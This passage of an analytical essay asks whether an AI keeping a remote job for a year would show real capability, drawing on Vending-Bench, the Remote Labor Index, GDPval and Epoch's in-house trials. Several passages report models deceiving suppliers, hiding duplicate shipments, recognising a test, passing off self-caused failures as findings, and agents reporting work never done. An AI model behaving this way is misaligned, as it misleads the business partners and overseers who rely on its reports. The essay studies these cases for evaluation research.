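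Mistakes also last longer in a job. An agent that makes an error in a benchmark loses marks, but the next task starts with a clean copy of the files. At work, a wrong price entered in February may be in the March forecast and in a customer's contract by April. The employee who entered it has to notice the error, work out where it has spread, and tell people who won't welcome the news.

Finally, the goal may change. A new manager arrives, the budget shrinks, or the company drops a product the worker has spent three months on. Sometimes nobody tells her, and she has to infer that her project has lost priority when she is no longer included in meetings. An agent in a benchmark normally has the same goal throughout. At OpenAI, researchers still set the priorities themselves and judge which results to pursue.

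### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model spends a simulated year running a vending machine in San Francisco. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The model finds suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and keeps notes. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others deliver late or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

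GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs ran three newer models in September and reported the results in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The older Grok 4.3 had ended with $35. A simulated year cost $104 in computing fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of getting worse, so staying coherent over thousands of messages no longer seems to be the main difficulty in this test.

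But the bank balance shows little about how the models earned the money. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had supplied it for months at certain prices. It had dealt with the distributor for only about three weeks, and it had taken about a fifth off the real prices. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. In a real business, suppliers might find out and stop selling to it.

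A simulated year also involves less than a year in a real job. A run has 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or roughly 8 to 16 per day, and the goal never changes. Some models may also know that the year is simulated. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, and *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, from the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), relays Andon Labs' explanation that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap, and it placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. A model that assumes its customers are fictional might do better, or at least differently, with real ones.

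Andon Labs also runs *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a competition close to Suleyman's million-dollar test in which models start real businesses. In early December 2026, eight of the businesses shown on its page had made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,142. One that offered same-day funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503. These results are poor next to the simulated profits, but many new businesses run by people lose money too, and a remote employee, unlike these models, joins a business that already has customers.

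### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose a worker has the same chance p each working day of avoiding any error bad enough to be fired for, and that the days are independent. The chance of lasting 250 working days is then p^250.

| Daily reliability | Average time between fatal errors | Chance of lasting the year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 days | 8% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 days | 78% |
| 99.96% | 2,500 days | 90% |

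A worker with a 90% chance of lasting the year thus makes a fatal error about once in ten working years. Short trials are bad at identifying such workers. In a four-week trial of 20 working days, 82% of workers with 99% daily reliability would pass, as would 98% of those with 99.9%, so the employer learns little from a pass about which kind of worker it has. Over a year, the more reliable workers are almost ten times as likely to last. This is a good reason to run a long test even if the job is the same every day.

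However, most errors at work are not fatal. Suppose the worker makes a potentially fatal error on 1% of days but repairs 90% of these errors before they do serious harm. The chance of a fatal day falls to 0.1%, and the chance of lasting the year rises from 8% to 78%. If the worker repairs 95% of them, it rises to 88%. A system that makes ten times as many errors as its human colleagues could therefore last as long as they do if it repaired nine out of ten and they repaired none. It would also last as long if its colleagues found and fixed those errors, but they would then be doing some of its work. Even with no repairs, a worker who errs on 1% of days has a 76% chance of lasting the year if the employer forgives three errors and dismisses on the fourth.

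The assumption that days are independent is also doubtful. An error in an agent's notes can recur every day until someone removes it. Failures also cluster by task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The figures for Opus 4.6 fit this pattern. If the model were equally likely to fail in each minute of every task, its 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but its 80% horizon is estimated at 70 minutes.

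Jobs may differ in the same way. A system with an average daily reliability of 99% might be 99.9% reliable in one job and 98.1% in another. It would then have a 78% chance of lasting the year in the first job and less than 1% in the second. The average chance is 39%, much better than the 8% in the table, but almost all of it comes from the first job, so whoever chooses the job could largely decide the result.

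### Is a year only 250 separate days?

Ngo suggests that people can break up even the proof of Fermat's last theorem. If so, a year of work may be only 250 separate days, and a system that could reliably do any one of them could do them all. A longer trial would then add only repetition. METR treats some long pieces of work this way, counting 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times because many people could work on them in parallel.

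We can check whether this is true of a particular job by imagining that the employer hires a different temp every day. The temps are equally able, and each leaves a written handover for the next. In a job processing simple insurance claims, they might do nearly as well as a permanent employee. The objection holds for that job, and a year in it mainly measures reliability. But temps would do a product manager's job very badly, because each would spend most of the day reading the notes, which would still leave out whatever the previous 100 temps hadn't thought to write down.

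The usual reply is that dividing up the work is the hard part. Someone has to choose the daily tasks, put them in order, and decide what each temp needs to know about the others' work. Nobody could have divided up Byrnes's months with the lidar in advance, because he found the useful concepts only by doing the work. METR's typical long task is similar. The agent debugs a complex system, and each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Nobody has a list of the steps when such a project starts, even though the list is easy to write afterwards and each step may look like an ordinary day's work.

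I think this reply is right about research and management but weaker for many other jobs, because companies have already divided much of their work into procedures and ticket queues.

A worker who is given that division doesn't have to work it out. The reply also doesn't show that a machine could never divide up the work itself. In 2023 Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would write better multi-step plans than any human across many domains, but that the best humans would still be better at sticking to a plan over several days. He added that writing down a plan doesn't get one very far, since the best plans often take the form "try X, see what happens, iterate". An agent following such a plan has to divide the work again after each result.

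What a work trial tests depends on who divides the job into tasks. If the developer's engineers turn it into 250 daily tickets before the system starts, a pass shows that the system can do the tickets. A system that gets only the job description and a manager who is often busy has to work out what to do each day.

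## How AI systems have done at paid remote work

In most tests of AI on paid work, someone has already divided the job into separate tasks. For each task, the system gets one brief and the files it needs, submits one result, and has no further contact with the client. These tests leave out most of the extra demands of holding a job for a year, but they show how often AI systems produce work that someone would pay for.

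AI systems' results on paid remote work vary widely by test. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares three tests. In February 2026, the best system on one of them, GDPval, did at least as well as human experts on 74% of tasks, while the best system on another, the Remote Labor Index, did at least as well as a professional on only 4% of projects.

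### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built the index with the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Remote Labor Index* that they recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding projects from elsewhere and discarding many unsuitable ones, they had 240.

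The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, game development, animation, audio and data analysis. One project is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company to go with a supplied voice-over. Each project consists of a written brief, input files, and the work the professional delivered. The professionals reported spending over 6,000 hours on the projects, for about $144,000 in total. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few very large projects raise these averages. Half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

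Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The team first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish, so evaluators now judge each result as a whole.

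The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would also agree about 95% of the time. Evaluators may have missed hidden flaws, since they spent an average of 11 minutes on work that often took a professional days. They may also have been too harsh on the AI systems, because they knew which result was the professional's and the freelancers probably sold samples they were proud of. A second professional with the same brief might not match those samples every time, so a human would not necessarily score 100%.

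The index also leaves out a lot of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, or requires a team, such as project management. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking, and work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The first three exclusions remove much of what distinguishes a job from a commission, and probably make the index easier than a job. The last may make it harder, because programming is one of the things AI does best.

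### How the first systems failed

In October 2025 the best system was Manus, a general-purpose agent, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Professionals had charged $1,720 for those six, 1.2% of the value of the whole set, so Manus succeeded mainly at cheaper projects. GPT-5's rate was 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.8%.

Mazeika and colleagues reviewed the evaluators' written explanations from roughly 400 evaluations to find out what had gone wrong. About 46% of the results were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted files, and 15% were inconsistent. Many had several faults. Some agents delivered 8 seconds of video when the client wanted 8 minutes. Others drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next, or floor plans that did not match the client's sketches.

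A person would have noticed most of these faults on opening the file. Many agents could not check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. They did better when most of the difficulty was in text or in generating a single image or sound. The successes included logos, sound effects for a retro video game, reports, and interactive charts.

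### The rise to 15.8%

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the record to 4.2%. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Many reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that this figure, the first published, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the run. The Center presumably finished the run and corrected the figure to 15.8%, since 16.1% of 218 projects is 35 successes and 15.8% of 240 is 38.

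Some of the rise comes from better working conditions. In the first round, according to Brand and Burnham, systems had an hour per project and computers with little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs for design, video, audio and documents, and a powerful graphics processor if the project needed one. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, the Center also added a second agent that reviewed each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

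However, the test conditions can't fully explain the differences in scores. Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first systems but scored only 3.75%. Opus 4.8 scored about half as much as Fable 5 under nearly the same conditions. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, $150 per project compared with $50, but it also costs more to run.

At up to $150 each, 240 attempts could cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 successes, which is more than the professionals charged for an average project. The true figure is lower because most attempts stayed within the budget, but someone also has to check all 240 results to find the 38 good ones.

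The failures have become harder to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its 3D model, which was untextured and misshapen. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier systems did, but the prongs that hold the stone were still crude. The Center judged that none of the three Fable 5 results on its page would pass as finished work.

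Fable 5 still led the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* on 23 July, before GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 were released, so 15.8% is probably too low for the best systems now. Some of the autumn models have scores on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, with 122 public tasks. In Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, GPT-5.6 Sol passes 30% of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra 43%, and the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, 46%. The two tests contain different work, so these figures can't be converted into RLI automation rates, but they make it unlikely that progress on the RLI stopped in July.

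### GDPval and APEX-Agents

To cover a wide range of the economy, OpenAI based GDPval on 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. People in these occupations do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list while following World Health Organization standards. Other experts compare the AI's result with a human expert's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

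APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its 480 tasks are shorter, but the system has to find what it needs among files from unrelated clients and half-finished projects. In one task, the system has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and the folder also contains material on privacy laws from elsewhere.

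| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Origin | Mostly past freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder for AI |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Typical result | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Office documents | A written answer |
| Judge | Humans, against a professional's work | Humans, against an expert's work | An AI, against a list of facts |
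| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The 74% on GDPval is GPT-5.2 Pro's score. The experts preferred its work to the human's in 60% of cases and rated the two equal in another 14%. With ties counted as half, it scored 67%, where 50% would be parity. All three scores in the table are from February, so they too predate the current models.

GDPval has some weaknesses that may inflate AI systems' scores. More than half of its tasks rely on web research, and about 5% are written as if from a date that has now passed. One requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a system tested later can look up what happened.

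APEX-Agents' reliance on an AI judge could be a more serious problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its own index and calibrated it on older models. The judge ranked newer models in roughly the right order, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score from human graders. The judge had the same trouble using professional software as the systems it was grading. APEX-Agents is less vulnerable to this problem because its judge checks answers for particular facts and rarely has to open a 3D model.

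### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.2 matched experts on GDPval but scored only 2.5% on the index. Both figures include ties with the human, so the way of counting can't explain the gap. Length doesn't seem to explain it either. The average project in the index takes a person about four times as long as a GDPval task, but the Center for AI Safety found that systems succeed about as often on the index's long projects as on its short ones. They can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician does quickly. The time horizons discussed earlier, which come mainly from software tasks, therefore don't apply to this work.

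Differences in the kind of work probably explain most of the gap. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing tasks, and the index mainly of visual and audio work. Models are much weaker with images and with programs operated by mouse. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites METR's finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for the tasks in its headline figures. The index's selection rules increase the difference, because evaluators had to be able to see or hear the results, which favoured multimedia projects.

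Tools also matter. Photoshop and some other standard design programs don't run on Linux, the operating system of the test computers, so the agents had to use free substitutes.

Another difference is how much one bad part can spoil the work. A client can still use a quote with a clumsy opening sentence, but not an advertisement in which the voice and the pictures drift out of sync. Average quality can be much higher than the success rate, as on Agents' Last Exam, where Gemini 4 Carbon gets an average score of 77% but passes only 46% of the tasks.

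The two results are compatible. GDPval is the better guide for an organisation that mostly needs documents drafted from complete instructions, while the index is more relevant to an animation studio. Neither score estimates the share of remote work that AI can do. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the newest Claude model often performs at the level of a human expert but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick adds that the gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

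### Tasks that are too self-contained

Brand and Burnham argue that a system with 100% on all three tests still couldn't replace the people who do this work, because the tasks are too self-contained. The system receives one fixed set of instructions and submits its result without any conversation. Workers often learn what a client wants only by showing a draft and hearing what is wrong with it.

GDPval and the index also give the AI system all the relevant information and almost nothing else. An office worker has to know that the information exists, find out who has it, and recognise which of two spreadsheets is out of date. APEX-Agents imitates some of this disorder, though Brand and Burnham can't say how realistically. None of the tests includes the policies, strategy and other business of a particular company. This matters less for freelance projects, since freelancers often don't know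 these things either.

They therefore expect AI systems with high scores to change jobs without eliminating them. People would do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results, as programmers already do.

The tests also cover a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the 923 occupations in an official US classification. Only 208 of these occupations have even one task with at least five benchmark questions. They include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners. Many of the missing occupations can't be done remotely, but even for the covered ones, the benchmarks usually test only a few tasks.

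### Trying AI on one's own job

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents three tasks from his own work. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, about as much effort as he would normally make when using AI, so a more patient user might have got better results.

Ho first asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The agent quickly made a working site, but its predictions differed greatly from the original's, and some features were missing.

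Ho then gave Claude Opus 4.5 survey data and asked for an article about it. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. He sent about forty comments over two rounds, much as his colleagues would for him. The model fixed some problems but introduced others, and he preferred to start from scratch. This is useful evidence because the large benchmarks allow no feedback, so they can't show whether a system would have corrected its mistakes if someone had pointed them out.

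The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter platform and to Epoch's website, which takes a person about two hours of dull work. Claude had trouble copying and pasting. ChatGPT's browser agent transferred the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The article was not sent, but in a real job that mistake could have got the worker dismissed.

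Ho gave AI a 50% chance of doing the website task on the first try by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028, and the article, with two rounds of comments, by around the end of 2028. He did not expect to be out of work by then. If AI could prepare good questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the recording. He thinks people who describe a job as "just doing Y" and then predict when AI will do Y tend to expect automation too early.

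Epoch has since turned this into a regular evaluation. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, including graphic design, planning research projects and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

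The models did well on coding and data analysis and worse on anything that required judgment. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. The conclusion would have misled anyone who read only that part, yet an evaluator using a checklist might still have given credit for a complete report.

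These results weaken the case that difficulty with pictures and sound explains most of the failures at real work. Much of Epoch's work is research and writing, and weaker models had reached parity on that kind of task in GDPval months earlier. Epoch's tasks differ in that they require the system to gather context and meet one particular employer's standards, which supports Brand and Burnham's objection.

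This evidence is limited because Epoch is one small organisation that studies AI, its own staff set the standard, and it used only 11 tasks. Epoch also dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If an evaluator removes each task that AI masters, the remaining tasks will always suggest that AI can't do the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including more recent ones, and found that none met the standard for employees.

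### From one project to a working year

A working year of about 2,000 hours is as long as 69 Remote Labor Index projects of mean length, or 174 of median length. At Fable 5's automation rate, a system would produce acceptable work on about 11 of the 69 projects, and few clients would keep using it for the full year with that record.

The system would need to succeed on about 97.5% of the projects to have roughly a 90% chance of no more than three rejections in the year, assuming the outcomes are independent. This estimate is rough and probably too strict, because a real employer would usually send poor work back before dismissing anyone, and would soon stop assigning the kinds of project the system always fails. But the calculation covers only work that arrives with a complete brief.

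None of these studies kept a system in one ordinary job for a year. The index comes closest in the amount of work, since its projects add up to more than three working years, but the projects are unrelated and come from hundreds of freelancers. Epoch's evaluation is more like a single job, because all its tasks come from one workplace and the people who judge the results know what the work is for. But the models still did separate tasks and did not have to deal with the consequences of their earlier decisions.

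The charting task that Epoch dropped is perhaps the closest example in these studies to an AI system being hired. Epoch now partly automates its basic charts in daily work because the results were good enough for its staff to use, but people still do the rest of the job.

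## Why keeping a job can mislead about the worker

If an AI system kept an entire job for a year, its employer would know that acceptable work had arrived every month at a price worth paying. Under the remote-year test, this would show that the system has the abilities the job seemed to need. But an employer who judges the work correctly can still be wrong about the worker, even leaving aside what goes on inside the system.

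### Easy jobs and managers who don't look

Some people seem to keep well-paid jobs while doing almost nothing. Stanford researcher Yegor Denisov-Blanch ran an algorithm over the code of more than 50,000 software engineers at hundreds of companies. About 9.5% of them produced less than a tenth as much as the median engineer, according to 404 Media's *Are Overemployed ‘Ghost Engineers’ Making Six Figures to Do Nothing?* The share was 14% among remote engineers and 6% among those in offices, as Bilic Arar reports in *About 10% of developers ‘do virtually nothing’*.

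These figures may be too high, because the algorithm measures only code, and an engineer can spend a useful week designing a system or helping colleagues. The team excludes such people when their company points them out, but this works only if the company knows what they do. Even if the true share were 3%, a fair number of employers would be paying for work they didn't get, and an AI system that did equally little might also keep a job for a year.

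Remote managers often check only whether a task is finished on time. In 2023, several remote workers told the magazine Vice that they held two to four full-time jobs at once with the help of AI tools. Mollman (2023) recounts their stories in the Fortune article *ChatGPT and its ilk are making it easier for remote workers*, but Fortune could not verify them.

A manager may also notice bad work and put up with it. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up whose other founders and employees were all AI agents. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he says they would phone him to report work they had never done. He thinks a company would normally ease out a person who did this. But all the agents did it, and he "just got used to it", estimating that about 10% of what they told him was made up. The start-up was also material for his podcast,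 so he had a reason to keep them that most employers wouldn't have.

A manager who reads only a few of a worker's reports might not notice that others contain invented material. Suppose a worker writes 200 reports a year, each with a 10% chance of containing something invented, and the manager reads ten of them closely. The chance that all ten are clean is 35%. For a more careful worker, with a 2% chance of a bad report, it is 82%. Ten clean reports are therefore only a little over twice as likely to come from the careful worker as from the first, if the manager initially thought either equally likely. A manager who read all 200 would find about 20 bad reports from the first worker and four from the second, which is much harder to overlook.

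### Help that the employer doesn't see

In 2012 a US infrastructure company found that one of its software developers, whom investigators called Bob, had hired a Chinese firm to do his job (Walker, 2013, *Nice work if you can outsource it*). Bob paid the firm less than a fifth of his six-figure salary and spent the day on Reddit and eBay. His quarterly performance reviews repeatedly named him the best developer in the building. The company caught him only because its security team noticed a connection from China, active on and off for over six months, and suspected malware. The reviewers may well have judged the code correctly, but they were wrong about who wrote it.

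AI now offers similar help at a much lower price. Anthropic (2025) investigated North Korean operatives who used its model Claude to get and keep remote technical jobs under false identities. They apparently could not write code, fix bugs or compose a professional email without it, yet they held engineering posts and delivered work that satisfied their employers. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with active employment, so they relied on it for daily work as well as interviews. Anthropic describes their technical competence as "simulated rather than possessed". Such operatives infiltrated more than 320 companies in 12 months, according to a count by the security company CrowdStrike (Fortune, 2025), though they may not all have been so dependent on AI.

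For the people involved, this is a plain false pass. The case is some evidence that Claude passed, since it supplied the skill, and the models of 2025 were much weaker than today's. But a person received the assignments, decided what to ask Claude, and carried the answers back to the team. Anthropic's evidence also consists largely of what these workers typed, which doesn't show how much their colleagues had to fix. The employers were judging the pair, so we can't infer from their satisfaction how either would have done alone.

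Colleagues who repair bad work often do so quietly. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp surveyed full-time employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but doesn't help get the task done. In the previous month, 40% had received some from a colleague (MacLellan, 2025, *AI promised to revolutionize productivity*). One project manager who received some from a supervisor felt too uncomfortable to confront her and did the work instead, so the supervisor's record would have shown a finished task. People may be more willing to complain to an AI system, but if sending the work back takes longer than fixing it, they will probably fix it themselves.

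Selecting a program's output is another kind of help, and it is easy to overlook because the helper writes nothing. According to the introduction to Racter's book, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, the text was "completely unedited" apart from a check for spelling. But Henrickson (2021), in *Constructing the Other Half of The Policeman’s Beard*, points out that William Chamberlain, one of the program's two creators, had chosen and ordered the pieces. The program's vocabulary also reportedly included some ready-made sentences, and one critic thought the text was printable only because of the collages an artist had made to illustrate it.

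A manager can make an unreliable system look reliable by selecting its best work. If a system writes a usable draft one time in five and the drafts are independent, a manager who asks for ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one usable draft. The company then has a good document, but it relied on the manager to recognise it. *Toward Better AI Milestones* would therefore allow no significant human input in its test of writing a good novel, so the AI would have to do its own editing, although most human novelists have editors.

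### The virtual employees at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI came fairly close to running a work trial on its own staff. It was developing "human emulators", AI systems meant to do anything a person can do on a computer, using the screen, keyboard and mouse. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human* (2026) relays an account by Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer who described the project on a podcast and left the company days later. Some emulators appeared on the organisation chart, and staff did not always know they were AIs. Several times, colleagues asked Ghori whether an AI listed as reporting to him was out that day, thinking it was a person.

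In another incident, an employee asked a virtual colleague for help and was told "Come to my desk", according to Rude Vulture's *xAI Ran Secret Tests Where AI Pretended to Be Human Employees*. The employee went there and found nothing. So the emulator passed for a person and made a silly mistake in the same message. An interrogator in the imitation game would have been on guard, but the employee had no reason to wonder whether a name on the organisation chart belonged to a human.

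None of this shows that the emulators were good at their work. Ghori reported that they had done some tasks perfectly without training on them, but he was describing his own team's product. His stories are about whether colleagues noticed the emulators, and a company can keep a name on its organisation chart for as long as it likes. xAI was both employer and developer, so it had commercial reasons to keep its virtual staff even if their work was poor. It could also improve them during the trial. When an emulator kept making the same error, the team watched recordings of people doing the task and looked for what the emulator had missed. An ordinary employer could not do this, and if the developer does it all year, the job record partly reflects its engineers' work.

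Novelty creates a similar problem outside AI companies. As with Racter's book, people may be more interested in who did the work than in the work itself, and a firm that has announced its first AI employee may be reluctant to dismiss it publicly. Newman also expects some companies to deploy AI before it is ready. Those systems will appear to pass the test for a while.

### What a job description leaves out

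When Ghori's team watched the recordings, they sometimes found about 20 steps that the workers had never mentioned. The workers agreed they did these steps and had forgotten to say so. People do much of their routine work without thinking about it, so they leave it out when they describe their jobs.

Descriptions written for human applicants leave out even more. An advertisement for an accounts clerk lists experience with spreadsheets, but not knowing that last month came before this month or suspecting an error in a bill for four million staplers, because every human applicant can do both. Exams for people have the same gap, as the driving test showed. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that these exams don't reward a candidate for answering "I don't know", though knowing when to say it matters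 a great deal at work.

A year of success in a job may not predict the same things about an AI system as about a person. If a woman has handled insurance claims well for a year, her manager can reasonably expect her to be able to train a newcomer, take minutes at a meeting, and notice that a colleague is upset. Claims work may have tested none of these abilities, but the manager knows from a lifetime of experience that they usually go together in people. An AI system's good year supports the same predictions only if the abilities also go together in systems of that kind, and someone has to find out whether they do.

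Davis's examples are old. He described champion Go programs that could not have played on a board one line wider, and programs that answered a school exam question about melting iron but might not know whether a person can fold a watermelon. Current language models are far broader, and one that does a job well is more likely to do a second job well than any Go program was. But they still make mistakes that a person with the same record would not. At Epoch, GPT-6 Astra could run an experiment and write it up, yet it presented failures caused by its own settings as a discovery. A human researcher who made that mistake would probably not have got as far as running the experiment.

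An employer can hide such gaps by rearranging the work. Davis notes that even a program without common sense can be useful if it stays within its speciality, receives only inputs it can handle, and has its worst errors caught. A support desk might send angry customers and unusual refunds to people and leave the rest to the system. After a year the system still has the title of support agent, but it has done only the part of the job that suits it, and the employer has stopped testing whether it can do the original job. Rearranging work this way is often sensible. Word processors replaced most of the work of typists even though they couldn't feed paper into a typewriter or give an opinion of a letter, because nobody needed them to.

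### Capable systems that would lose the job

A capable AI can also fail a trial because of rules that exclude machines. LinkedIn does not allow robots to use its service, and it soon banned all of Ratliff's agents but one. The remaining agent, Kyle, was the start-up's chief executive and had gathered over 300 connections with its posts. LinkedIn's marketing department invited it to speak to more than 500 employees by video, and the company banned it the next day. An AI recruiter or salesperson that needed a LinkedIn account could lose its job this way, however good it was. An AI could also fail because it couldn't open a bank account, sign a contract or pass an identity check, or because a security policy gave only human staff access to the payroll system.

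The result can also depend on price. A system that costs $8,000 a month to run will probably lose a job that a person would do for $5,000. If computing prices halve by the following year, the same system can keep that job without being any more capable.

Weak vision is a less clear case. A system might write excellent reports and still lose an accounts job because it misreads scanned receipts. A blind accountant could have trouble with the same scans, and nobody would take this as a sign of low intelligence. The system's dismissal is a false fail if the trial is meant to test reasoning, but not if it is meant to test whether the system can do whatever remote workers ordinarily do.

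A worker can also lose a job because the job itself disappears. Macrohard, the xAI project on which Ghori had worked, was reportedly on "pause" by March 2026, after its leader left within weeks of taking over (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). About a dozen senior engineers had also left. If the emulators lost their places as a result, the loss would reflect xAI's staffing more than the quality of their work.

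Employers also dismiss people, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes for bad ones, so a result for an AI system means little without a comparison group of people who start the same job at about the same time, under the same managers. If the employer dismisses four of 20 systems and three of 20 people, the systems have done about as well as the people. If it dismisses nobody, the job may be too easy to keep for the trial to reveal much. The comparison should count only dismissals for poor work, because people also resign to move house or take a better offer. An AI system does neither, so counting who is still there after a year would make it look better than it is.

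### What employers find out

Defenders of the test can reply that all these errors become less likely with time. While an examiner sees a few hours of prepared work, an employer sees what happens afterwards, when a customer complains or a forecast turns out wrong, and can give the worker something different to do next week. Colleagues also talk to each other, so a serious weakness is hard to hide from all of them for a year.

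Lange (2007), in *The Speed of Employer Learning*, estimates that employers' initial errors about how productive workers are fall by half within three years, which he considers quick. At a steady rate, only about a fifth of the error would disappear in the first year. Learning may be faster at the start, but much of the employer's initial error would still remain after a one-year trial. Learning might take longer with AI systems, because employers have less experience of how they fail. Two supervisors of the same person also agree only moderately about how good that person is at the job, so the verdict should not depend on one manager.

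Unlike Bob's employer, an employer of an AI system can have software record every file the system opens, every message it sends and every correction a colleague makes. A reviewer could use that record to find out who did the work and how often someone had to fix it. But an employer who already finds the work worth the money has little reason to spend time reading the record.

Such an employer may even prefer a worker whose conduct it would reject if it knew about it. Novak (2026) reports in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than the older Opus 4.6 in Andon Labs' simulated vending business after Anthropic removed some business training. According to Andon Labs, that training had contributed to dishonest dealing. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have preferred the model that had it.

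## The objection that many narrow skills would be enough to pass

An AI system might do a job well enough for an attentive employer to keep it for a year, without secret help, by relying on many narrow skills that its developers prepared one at a time. Such a system could do everything that came up in that job and be useless in another.

### Descartes and the clock

This objection is older than computers. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked and acted like people, and he proposed two ways to tell them apart from real people. The first was to talk to them. He thought a machine might cry out when someone touched it in a particular place, but could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even very dull people can. The second was to watch the machine act in many different situations. Because it lacked the "universal instrument" of reason,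 it would eventually fail when it faced a situation its parts were not arranged to handle.

Descartes said it was "morally impossible" for one machine to have enough arrangements for "all the occurrences of life". In the language of his time, this meant that such a machine was impossible for practical purposes, not that it was a contradiction.

Descartes reasoned the same way about animals. Some animals do certain things better than people but show no skill at many others. If doing some things better proved that they had minds, he argued, they would have more reason than we do and would surpass us at everything. He concluded that their skill comes from the way nature built them, just as a clock made of wheels and weights can measure time more exactly than a person can.

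Descartes thought that competence at everything would be a very good sign of reason, but that great skill at one thing was no sign of it. A critic of the remote-year test can use this to argue that keeping one job is like a clock keeping time, while a defender can use it to argue that a year of work is varied enough to resemble ordinary life, so no machine could have a separate mechanism for every task.

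### Kludge AI and the mapped road

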